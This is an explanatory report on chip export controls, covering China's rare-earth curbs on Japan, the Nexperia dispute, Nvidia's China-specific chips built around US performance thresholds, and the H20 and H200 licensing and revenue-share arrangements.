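An etching machine uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to cut patterns into a wafer. The plasma also eats away at the inside of the machine, and particles that flake off can ruin chips. Toolmakers therefore protect some parts with a coating that contains yttrium, a rare earth, as 王 (2026), in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, explains. The yttrium reaches a Japanese toolmaker in four steps:

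1. A Chinese refinery separates yttrium oxide from ore. China has about 99 percent of the world's capacity for separating heavy rare earths, so even ore from Myanmar usually goes there.
2. A materials company such as Mitsui Kinzoku processes the oxide into a coating material.
3. A parts maker applies the coating. AGC, a Japanese glass and chemicals company, uses yttrium for this.
4. A toolmaker such as Tokyo Electron puts the parts into new machines or sends them out as spares.

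China has almost stopped selling yttrium oxide to Japan. Its sales fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Japan's total imports fell by about 70 percent, to 294 tonnes. These figures imply that Japan roughly tripled its purchases from other countries, from about 90 tonnes to 280, but that this replaced only about a fifth of the supply it lost from China.

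In November yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe, 125 times the Chinese price. A chipmaking machine needs little of it, though. Even 10 kilograms would cost about $11,500, a trivial sum for a machine that sells for millions. Toolmakers can therefore afford the oxide, but they may not be able to find it.

So far the shortage has hurt materials companies more than toolmakers. TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026), citing Nikkei, found no major disruption to Japanese equipment production by August. AGC was still operating normally and looking for substitutes. The memory maker Kioxia also reported no stoppage, according to 吳's *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* (2026). But companies are relying on their stockpiles, and in October the Financial Times reported that Japan had only a few months' supply left. Japan's industry minister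 denied this, and outsiders can't check because the government keeps the size of its reserves secret.

Some of the damage falls on China. Mitsui had planned to sell its coating material to Chinese equipment companies and opened a sales office in Liaoning in April. By August it had almost nothing to export and was thinking of closing the office.

### The 2025 truce

In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including yttrium, in retaliation for American tariffs, Jackson, Lampert and colleagues reported for Reuters. In October it announced much broader controls, which covered five more rare earths, processing technology and some battery materials, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also claimed authority over certain foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value,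 compared with the general American threshold of 25 percent. Officials would have judged any application connected with advanced chips, or the machines that make them, case by case.

On 29 September, ten days before the October controls, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule was meant to stop listed Chinese companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries, and it would have covered thousands of firms.

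Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. China then paused its October controls for a year, and Washington suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year from 10 November. The US suspension is the clearest case of a government loosening an export control after Chinese retaliation. Both sides also made concessions on tariffs and other trade measures, so the suspension can't be matched with any single Chinese concession. Washington kept its controls on advanced chips, HBM and chipmaking equipment.

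China has extended its pause on new rare earth controls to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It has also extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports. Both governments extended the truce, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), so the subsidiaries rule probably remains suspended too.

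The truce hasn't prevented new American controls. On 16 November 2026, a week after China extended its pause, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. China can also still use the April 2025 licences. It sent the United States about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide in March 2026 and none in May or June, 王 reports. When American officials asked for more rare earths in a call on 6 November, the Chinese side brought up recent American restrictions.

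### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips in enormous numbers, many of them for cars. It is based in the Netherlands but belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States put on its Entity List in December 2024. The subsidiaries rule would have extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia.

On 30 September 2025, the day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. He said its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was endangering know-how and production in Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended Zhang about a week later. Karremans denied acting under American pressure, but court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

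China responded on 4 October by barring exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged about 70 percent of the chips the company made in Europe. Within weeks carmakers were running short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. After Trump and Xi met, China began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia after the Dutch government backed down. The court kept Zhang suspended, and the dispute is now in both Dutch and Chinese courts. A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that Nexperia sued Wingtech and others in the Netherlands in November 2026 for damages it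 puts at $2 billion. The Amsterdam court then ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

Court-appointed officials are looking for investors in Nexperia. Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the company, but they deny planning to do so (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

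Karremans's order concerned the control of a company, so suspending it did not loosen the Dutch rules on chipmaking equipment, which stayed in place throughout. China also had unusual leverage over Nexperia because the company has packaging plants there. ASML, by contrast, assembles its lithography machines in Veldhoven, though it needs rare-earth magnets for their moving stages.

China has recently offered the Dutch more rewards than threats. In November 2026 the two countries' foreign ministers signed a declaration that called their dialogue on export controls important. By June China's exports of rare earths and related products to the Netherlands had risen 121 percent in a year, while those to Japan had fallen 44 percent. TrendForce relays speculation that China is protecting its access to Dutch equipment. A more ordinary explanation for some of the increase is that goods bound for the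 rest of Europe often land in Rotterdam.

### Japan and the dispute over Taiwan

China threatened Japan over chip controls before it cut off any minerals. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned of severe retaliation if Japan further restricted equipment sales and servicing, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals. Japan proposed more controls a few months later anyway. *Japan plans to curb exports of chips and quantum-computing tech* (Negishi, 2025) reported another Chinese warning, but the controls took effect in May 2025.

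China still sold Japan hundreds of tonnes of yttrium oxide that year. Exports of controlled metals collapsed only after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November that Japan might respond militarily if China attacked Taiwan. Japan had added no important chip controls in the meantime. The timing strongly suggests that the dispute over Taiwan caused the collapse.

Business Recorder reports that shipments of terbium and dysprosium oxide stopped after November, and that yttrium oxide shipments almost stopped after December. China didn't formally ban dual-use exports for military purposes until 6 January. Officials could evidently stop the trade without a ban by leaving licence applications unanswered. *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* (Chavez, 2026) reports that China didn't specify which goods the January ban covered, so civilian companies were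 unsure whether it applied to them. Proterial, a magnet maker, received licences for some shipments up to November 2025 but had received no new ones by July.

China added named targets in February and again in June. *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026) reports that the June round put 20 Japanese organisations under an export ban and 20 under closer checks. The targets it names include defence research institutes, an engineering company and a drone company. China's foreign ministry gave Japan's "remilitarization" and alleged nuclear ambitions as the reason for the controls, according to *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (Global Times, 2026). The ministry did not mention chip equipment. Its stated reason fits the timing of the controls, although governments can hide their motives.

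China has retaliated selectively. Jennings and Nurmamat (2026) found that it sent Japan no gallium in the first two months of 2026, down from about 8,000 kilograms a year earlier, while its shipments of finished magnets rose. 吳 relays a Nikkei analysis that suggests a commercial motive, since Japanese companies will come to depend more on China if they can get Chinese parts but not the materials to make their own.

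Japan has kept its chip controls. In October it asked the United States to persuade China to ease the restrictions, according to the Financial Times report summarised by Наумова (2026), in *FT*. Chinese pressure may therefore make Japan more willing to do what Washington asks on equipment. Japanese toolmakers will remain exposed until new supplies arrive. Shin-Etsu Chemical plans to spend at least ¥35 billion on a refinery that can process yttrium, and the trading house Sojitz hopes to get more medium and heavy rare earths from Malaysia in late 2027 at the earliest.

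### South Korea

China's best-known retaliation against South Korea was over missile defence. After Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American anti-missile system, China stopped group tours to South Korea and forced the retailer Lotte to close most of its stores in China. Relations improved in October 2017, after South Korea said it was not considering any more of the systems, though it kept the one it had.

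More recent measures have targeted Korean companies for helping the United States. In April 2025 South Korean media reported that China had warned companies not to send American defence firms products containing Chinese rare earths. That October China banned dealings with five American subsidiaries of the shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, accusing them of assisting a US investigation into Chinese shipping. China suspended the ban under the truce. None of these measures was a response to South Korea's chip controls, which are few.

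Samsung and SK Hynix could have gained from Chinese retaliation in 2023, when China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips. American officials asked Seoul to discourage the two companies from taking the sales Micron lost. South Korea's government left the decision to the companies.

The restrictions on Japan are now hurting South Korean toolmakers too. Lenses for carbon dioxide lasers, which cut wafers and drill holes in chip packaging, often contain germanium and mostly come from Japan. A Korean laser maker told ETNews (2026), in *中 광물 수출 통제, 반도체 소부장 공급망 위기 현실*, that one Japanese supplier had about a year's stock of germanium at the start of 2026 and has almost run out. Waiting times for the lenses have grown from at most a year to three or four years. South Korea can still buy gallium directly from China with a licence, but it struggles to get gallium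 nitride wafers processed in Japan.

### Why a lack of new controls proves little

The Netherlands has added no major equipment controls of its own since April 2025, and Japan has added none since May. Chinese retaliation may have discouraged them, but so may their companies' lost sales or resentment of the MATCH Act. They may also have had little left to add, because both had already put most of the machines they make under export controls.

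Suppose an ally adds controls in 40 percent of years if it ignores Chinese threats, and in 10 percent if the threats work. The chance of a year without new controls is then 60 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the threats work should raise that estimate only to 60 percent after seeing such a year.

Several years without new controls would be stronger evidence that Chinese threats deter governments, but only if nothing else was discouraging new controls. A government withdrawing a draft rule after a Chinese warning would be even stronger evidence. The nearest public example is Japan in 2024 and 2025, but the Japanese government went ahead with its controls. China's warnings may still have influenced what Japan left out, such as a general ban on servicing machines in China, which China had warned against.

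## Nvidia's chips designed for the Chinese market

Since 2022 Nvidia has made a series of chips for China, most of them just under the US export limits in force at the time. Nvidia's response to these limits is easier to see than the effect of a threat on a government that does nothing, because Nvidia publishes the speed of its chips and the US government publishes the speeds it restricts.

### The 2022 limits and the A800

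American export rules measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). An AI processor mostly multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the results to a running total, and each such step counts as two operations. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number. Shorter numbers are quicker to multiply, so a chip that does 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers can often do 200 trillion on 8-bit ones, and scores 1,600 either way. If the scores differ, the highest one counts, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The rule excludes the doubled speeds that chipmakers sometimes advertise for chips that can skip zeros.

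In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, the link speed given in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). BIS evidently set these limits to cover Nvidia's A100, from 2020. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

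A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and link speed. Nvidia therefore made the A800, which calculates as fast as the A100 but has a slower link of 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same with its next chip, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, had a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but was legal because its link was slower.

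The speed of the links between chips matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Moving the same data takes one and a half times as long at 400 gigabytes a second as at 600. But if chips spend a fifth of their time waiting for data at the faster speed, the slower links make the whole job only a tenth longer, and programmers can reduce that delay by having the chips calculate while the data moves. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a model on a few thousand H800s and wrote software to make up for the slower links.

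### The 2023 limits and the H20

BIS stopped using link speed as a test in October 2023, the National Law Review reported. BIS wanted to restrict chips that the first rule did not cover but that were still useful for training advanced AI with military uses, according to a BIS statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily.

It also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that this was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.0. Cutting it in half would have given each half a TPP of only 2,496 but left the density at 6.0.

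Under the new limits, a data-centre chip needed a licence for China if it had any of the following:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, and a density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP from 1,600 up to 2,400, and a density of 3.2 or more.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed chips in the stricter of two categories if they had a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. For data-centre chips in the less strict category, exporters could notify BIS of a sale instead of applying for an ordinary licence.

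Nvidia responded by selling China the H20, which does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 85 percent fewer than the H100. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, or 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. It is still a full-sized chip, with an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, under the limit of 3.2. Nvidia could not have saved much money by using a smaller chip, because at that TPP anything below 740 square millimetres would have been too dense.

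Two cheaper chips, the L20 and the L2, came out alongside the H20. The L20 is just below the density limit of 3.2, and the L2 is just below a TPP of 1,600, below which the density limits don't apply. Nvidia must have designed the three chips around the rules, since each is near a different limit.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link, gigabytes a second | Memory speed, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
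| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | 64 | 0.9 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 64 | 0.3 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H200 is a standard Nvidia chip, not one designed for China, and has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. Nvidia sold it to China under licence until November 2026, when it said it would stop, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

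Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, the best Nvidia chip available in the United States, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, then the best one China could buy. With the H200, the gap was 3.54 times, the same as under the 2022 limits, when China could buy the H800. These ratios overstate the difference for some work because the B300 gets its highest score from 4-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, it is a little more than twice as fast as the H200.

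### Why the H20 is good at running models

The 2023 limits did not cover memory. Nvidia gave the H20 96 gigabytes of HBM with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100. The H20 also kept the H100's full link speed, because BIS no longer limited it. After BIS restricted HBM in December 2024, China could still get it by buying H20s.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read nearly all of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory and do about two operations with each weight.

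A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate each token, the H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and less than half a millisecond for the arithmetic. The H100 does the arithmetic several times faster but takes 21 milliseconds to read the weights. For a single user, the H20 could therefore generate up to 57 tokens a second and the H100 only about 48.

When a chatbot serves many users at once, the processor reads the model's weights once for all of them, but the arithmetic increases with each user. The arithmetic starts to take longer than the reading at about 37 users on the H20 and about 300 on the H100. The H100 is therefore faster in a busy service, although long conversations favour the H20 because the processor also has to keep reading stored data about each one.

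Training processes thousands of tokens at once, so arithmetic speed usually matters most. Matching 1,000 H100s would take about 6,700 H20s, which would also need more electricity and networking.

### Gaming and workstation cards

BIS excluded some non-data-centre chips, such as high-end gaming chips, from the 2023 controls, according to Baker McKenzie. If a company does not design or market a chip for data centres, the density limits don't apply and the chip can have a TPP of up to 4,800, twice the maximum Nvidia could give the H20.

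Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reports that Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card was about 10 percent over that limit. The company therefore made a slower 4090D for China and later a 5090D. Nvidia advertises the 5090D at 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which includes the doubling for skipped zeros. Halving that figure and multiplying by four bits gives 4,750, just under the limit of 4,800. Tom's Hardware puts the cut from the standard 5090 at almost 23 percent, but it must have been about 29 percent, because a 23 percent cut would have left the card over the limit.

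The US government added memory speed to its export rules in April 2025, when it halted H20 sales and began to require licences for other chips with comparable memory or link speeds. It imposed these rules through letters to companies instead of a published regulation. Reuters later reported that the memory limit was 1.4 terabytes a second. Nvidia then prepared another gaming card, the 5090 DD. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps GeForce RTX 5090 DD For China As Export-Compliant Model*, it has as many processing cores as the 5090D but a narrower connection to memory, 384 bits wide at 28 gigabits a second per bit. That works out at 1.34 terabytes a second, compared with 1.79 for the 5090D.

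Nvidia planned to replace the H20 in data centres with the RTX Pro 6000D, which uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM and doesn't use TSMC's advanced packaging. Early reports called a chip based on it the B40 and gave an expected price of $6,500 to $8,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for the H20, according to HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions*. Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX 6000D “Blackwell Pro For China” Tested* found that the 6000D has 17 percent fewer cores, less memory and lower clock speeds than the version for other countries. Reuters gave its memory bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes a second, just below the limit of 1,400.

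In September 2026 Nvidia introduced the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card with as many cores as the 5090 (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*). TweakTown's *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU* (2026) lists its memory speed as 1.4 terabytes a second, presumably a rounded figure. That is about a third of the H20's memory speed, but if Nvidia set the card's TPP close to 4,800, its arithmetic speed is about twice the H20's. It would then be better than the H20 at some training jobs and worse at answering a single user quickly.

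### The B30A and AMD's MI308

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was developing a chip called the B30A for China. The B300 joins two large chips, and the B30A would be one of them, with HBM and a fast link. The ratios in Del Sozzo and colleagues imply a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300. The B30A would have half that, about 28,000, which is almost six times the 4,800 limit and 12 times the H20's TPP. Halving a chip doesn't change its performance density, so the B30A would fail that test too. Nvidia could sell it only if the government granted licences, so the B30A, unlike the H20, depended on a change in policy.

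Nvidia also planned to ship small batches of another AI chip designed for Chinese customers by the end of 2026, according to two employees cited in Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*.

AMD made the MI308, a slower version of its MI300X, for China, but has published much less about it than Nvidia has about the H20. The MI300X does about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 20,900, so AMD must have cut TPP by at least 77 percent to get below 4,800. How much more it had to cut depends on which parts of the large MI300X package count towards the chip's area.

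### Compliance or circumvention

In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. It published exact limits, so companies could reasonably conclude that they were free to sell anything below them. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China, except the most advanced ones, as Becher recounts. Nine days earlier, she had warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a limit and it let China do AI, she would restrict it the next day. She left office in January 2025 without restricting the H20.

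Nvidia's defenders also argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American software. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which Del Sozzo and colleagues consider ahead of AMD's and Intel's equivalents. If developers in China could not buy Nvidia chips, they would have to rewrite their programs for Huawei's, and would find and fix the faults in Huawei's software as they did so. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

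Selling Nvidia chips in China may hold back Huawei by keeping developers on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, but Huawei's small output weakens this argument. A forecast cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2.2 percent in 2027. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an extra Nvidia chip in China adds to the country's computing power without displacing a Huawei chip. Beijing also wants developers to switch to Chinese chips, so their attachment to CUDA may only delay the change.

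Critics say Nvidia followed the letter of the rules but defeated their purpose. They are largely right about the A800 and H800. Nvidia did not reduce the chips' arithmetic speed, and within about a year BIS decided that such chips were still useful for training. But BIS's own rule left this gap by allowing exports of chips of any speed if their links to other chips were slow enough.

The H20 is harder to judge. It is a poor chip for training, so selling it was consistent with a rule meant to slow the development of new models, but its limits did little to restrict how much AI Chinese companies could run. Slowing development and limiting use have also become harder to separate, because developers now train models partly by having them generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, and the H20 is well suited to generating answers.

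*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues that limits on hardware are futile because Chinese developers keep finding ways to get more out of chips that need no licence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more favourable to the limits. It says the October 2023 rules covered the relevant chips, so smuggling replaced legal workarounds. It also points out that methods for training on scattered, weaker hardware usually make large systems more efficient too. Better software therefore doesn't necessarily close the gap between a developer with H20s and one with B300s.

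Any exact export limit encourages companies to trade in products that fall just outside it. Chinese chipmakers bought ASML machines just outside the Dutch limits, though ASML had not designed them to avoid those limits. The Dutch government could fairly point out that the United States let Nvidia sell chips right up to a published limit for years, while the MATCH Act would bar ASML from selling any immersion machine to a Chinese-owned factory.

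### How many chips, and for what

Chinese companies had ordered about $70 billion worth of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500s by November 2026, at $11,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, which relays a Bloomberg report. That would be more than 6 million cards, but Nvidia expected to deliver only about 1 percent of them, or tens of thousands, over the following months. Buyers may have ordered more than they wanted because they expected a shortage.

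ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were among the customers. They run some of China's largest data centres, and they probably want millions of cards for those rather than for their employees' workstations. The 2023 exemption depends on how Nvidia designs and markets a chip, but a buyer can put a workstation card in a server.

According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which the company is not allowed to export to China. Some of that training may have taken place in data centres abroad. The specifications of the Chinese versions therefore don't show which chips trained China's best models.

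BIS's rule of November 2026 tries to deal with this by measuring data centres as well as chips. Exporters now need a licence for restricted chips if they know that a data centre anywhere will use them to provide companies based in China with a combined TPP of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H200s would reach that. BIS counts linked data centres as one, because an operator might otherwise try to stay below the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several sites.

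## The 2025 reversal on the H20 and what followed

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under the American limits, and for more than a year it sold the chip in China without a licence. In April 2025 the US government stopped the sales. Three months later it reversed that decision, and then asked for part of the revenue. During the same years it was asking Dutch and Japanese companies to give up sales to China on security grounds, so allied governments had reason to pay attention.

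### April 2025: the H20 needs a licence

On 9 April 2025 American officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, or to Chinese companies anywhere. Five days later they said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia (2025), their reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Sales for that purpose had needed a licence since 2022, whatever the chip's speed. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report, said Tencent had already put H20s into a site for training a large model, probably in breach of the supercomputer rules.

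Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion of H20 inventory and orders to suppliers. The charge came to $4.5 billion, because the company could reuse some of the materials. That was about a tenth of the quarter's revenue. Nvidia (2025) reported in May that its gross margin had fallen from 73.0 to 60.5 percent, and the charge accounted for most of the fall. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on the MI308, its chip for China.

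Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks before the order. Chinese buyers were probably stockpiling some of them, since they had good reason to expect tighter rules.

### July and August: licences for 15 percent

In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that it would get licences. Officials issued the first ones in August, and on 11 August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed chips. Fortune (2025) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model for other companies.

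Trump described a firm agreement, but Nvidia was more guarded. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), on 27 August, finance chief Colette Kress said officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15 percent of revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. So no public text defined what counted as revenue or set a date for payment. In a filing quoted by Capital Brief, Nvidia warned investors that any request for a share of its revenue could expose the company to lawsuits.

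Nvidia had shipped nothing under the licences by that date. Kress thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if politics allowed, but it sold about $50 million. Fifteen percent of that is $7.5 million, and no evidence has emerged that Nvidia paid it.

AMD did better, reporting about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December that the company was ready to pay the 15 percent. That would have been nearly $60 million, though it is unclear whether the government ever received it.

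### Was the revenue share legal?

The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court has applied this strictly, and in 1998 it struck down a harbour tax on exports that the government had defended as a fee for using the ports. The Court held that a fee has to match the service provided, and the harbour tax depended on the value of the cargo. A 15 percent share of revenue has the same weakness, because the work of processing a licence doesn't grow in proportion to the value of the chips.

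The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences, is also an obstacle because it bars any fee for submitting, processing or considering an application.

Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay because they wanted the licences. Washington could have refused the licences altogether, so the offer left both companies better off than a refusal. But their consent is a weak defence of the arrangement, because a ban on export taxes would mean little if the government could avoid it by getting the exporter to agree first.

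Hardly anyone was in a position to sue over the arrangement, which gave it a more practical protection. Nvidia and AMD did not want to fight the agency that decides on their licences, and anyone else would have struggled to show a court that the payment had harmed them. No court appears to have ruled on the arrangement before the administration replaced it.

### Beijing discourages buyers

The H20 sold badly mainly because Chinese officials didn't want companies to buy it. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, including hidden ways to track it or switch it off. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. In August Bloomberg reported that officials had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop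 testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had meant as a replacement.

The security worry had some basis, since members of the US Congress had proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location. Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that this had insulted senior Chinese officials. Any of these would have been reason enough to discourage purchases.

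### The H200 and a tariff on the way to China

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive a 25 percent share. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that he called the payment a tariff. The administration wrote rules for the H200 sales, which it had not done for the H20.

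The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second. Those limits admit the H200, and also AMD's MI325X. To qualify, an exporter must certify among other things that:

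- sales to China won't delay any American order or use up factory capacity needed for American customers
- shipments of the chip to China will come to no more than half of those to customers in the United States
- the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment, in the United States, before export.

The testing condition makes the tariff possible. TSMC manufactures the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia would normally have no reason to send chips bound for China through the United States. But the new policy covers only exports from the United States, and shipments from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. The chips therefore enter the United States, where the importer pays a 25 percent tariff that Trump ordered in January, before going on to China.

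The tariff is easier to defend than the revenue share. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and an importer pays the tariff to the customs service whether or not BIS later grants a licence. But routing the chips through the United States has no commercial purpose, and the tariff exempts chips for American data centres, so it falls largely on chips that are about to leave the country. A court might conclude that it is in effect an export tax.

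The January rule also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so on paper Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

### First deliveries, then a halt

Beijing also held up the H200. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials told import agents not to bring the chips in, according to Reuters. By July, the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

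In August China began to allow some chip imports, deciding case by case as Washington did for exports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips and that Beijing wanted most of the chips to stay outside the mainland.

The first deliveries brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July, at a lower profit margin than the company's average, according to Caixin. Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, or 2.2 percent of the data-centre revenue reported in *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國* (黃, 2026).

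| Quarter ending | Chip | American terms | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | H20 | No licence needed until 9 April | $4.6 billion |
| 27 July 2025 | H20 | Licence required | None |
| 26 October 2025 | H20 | Licences, with 15 percent expected | About $50 million |
| 26 July 2026 | H200 | Licences, with a 25 percent tariff | Under $0.9 billion |
| 25 October 2026 | H200 | Licences, with a 25 percent tariff | $2.4 billion |

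In the three quarters with licensed sales, those sales totaled at most $3.3 billion, less than Nvidia earned from the H20 in the ten weeks before the April 2025 order.

Many more H200s may be just outside mainland China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Keeping chips in Hong Kong could satisfy both governments, because American export rules treat it as part of China but it lies outside the mainland.

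The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, though. If the company had counted all those chips in its $3.3 billion of sales, it would have charged less than $5,500 for each, but Reuters had earlier reported a price of about $27,000. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sales to China.

On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's limits may have contributed, but sales had been growing under them. The timing suggests that American politics led to the halt. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before over personal conduct that included a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, told investors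 that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company also set up a board committee to oversee export controls.

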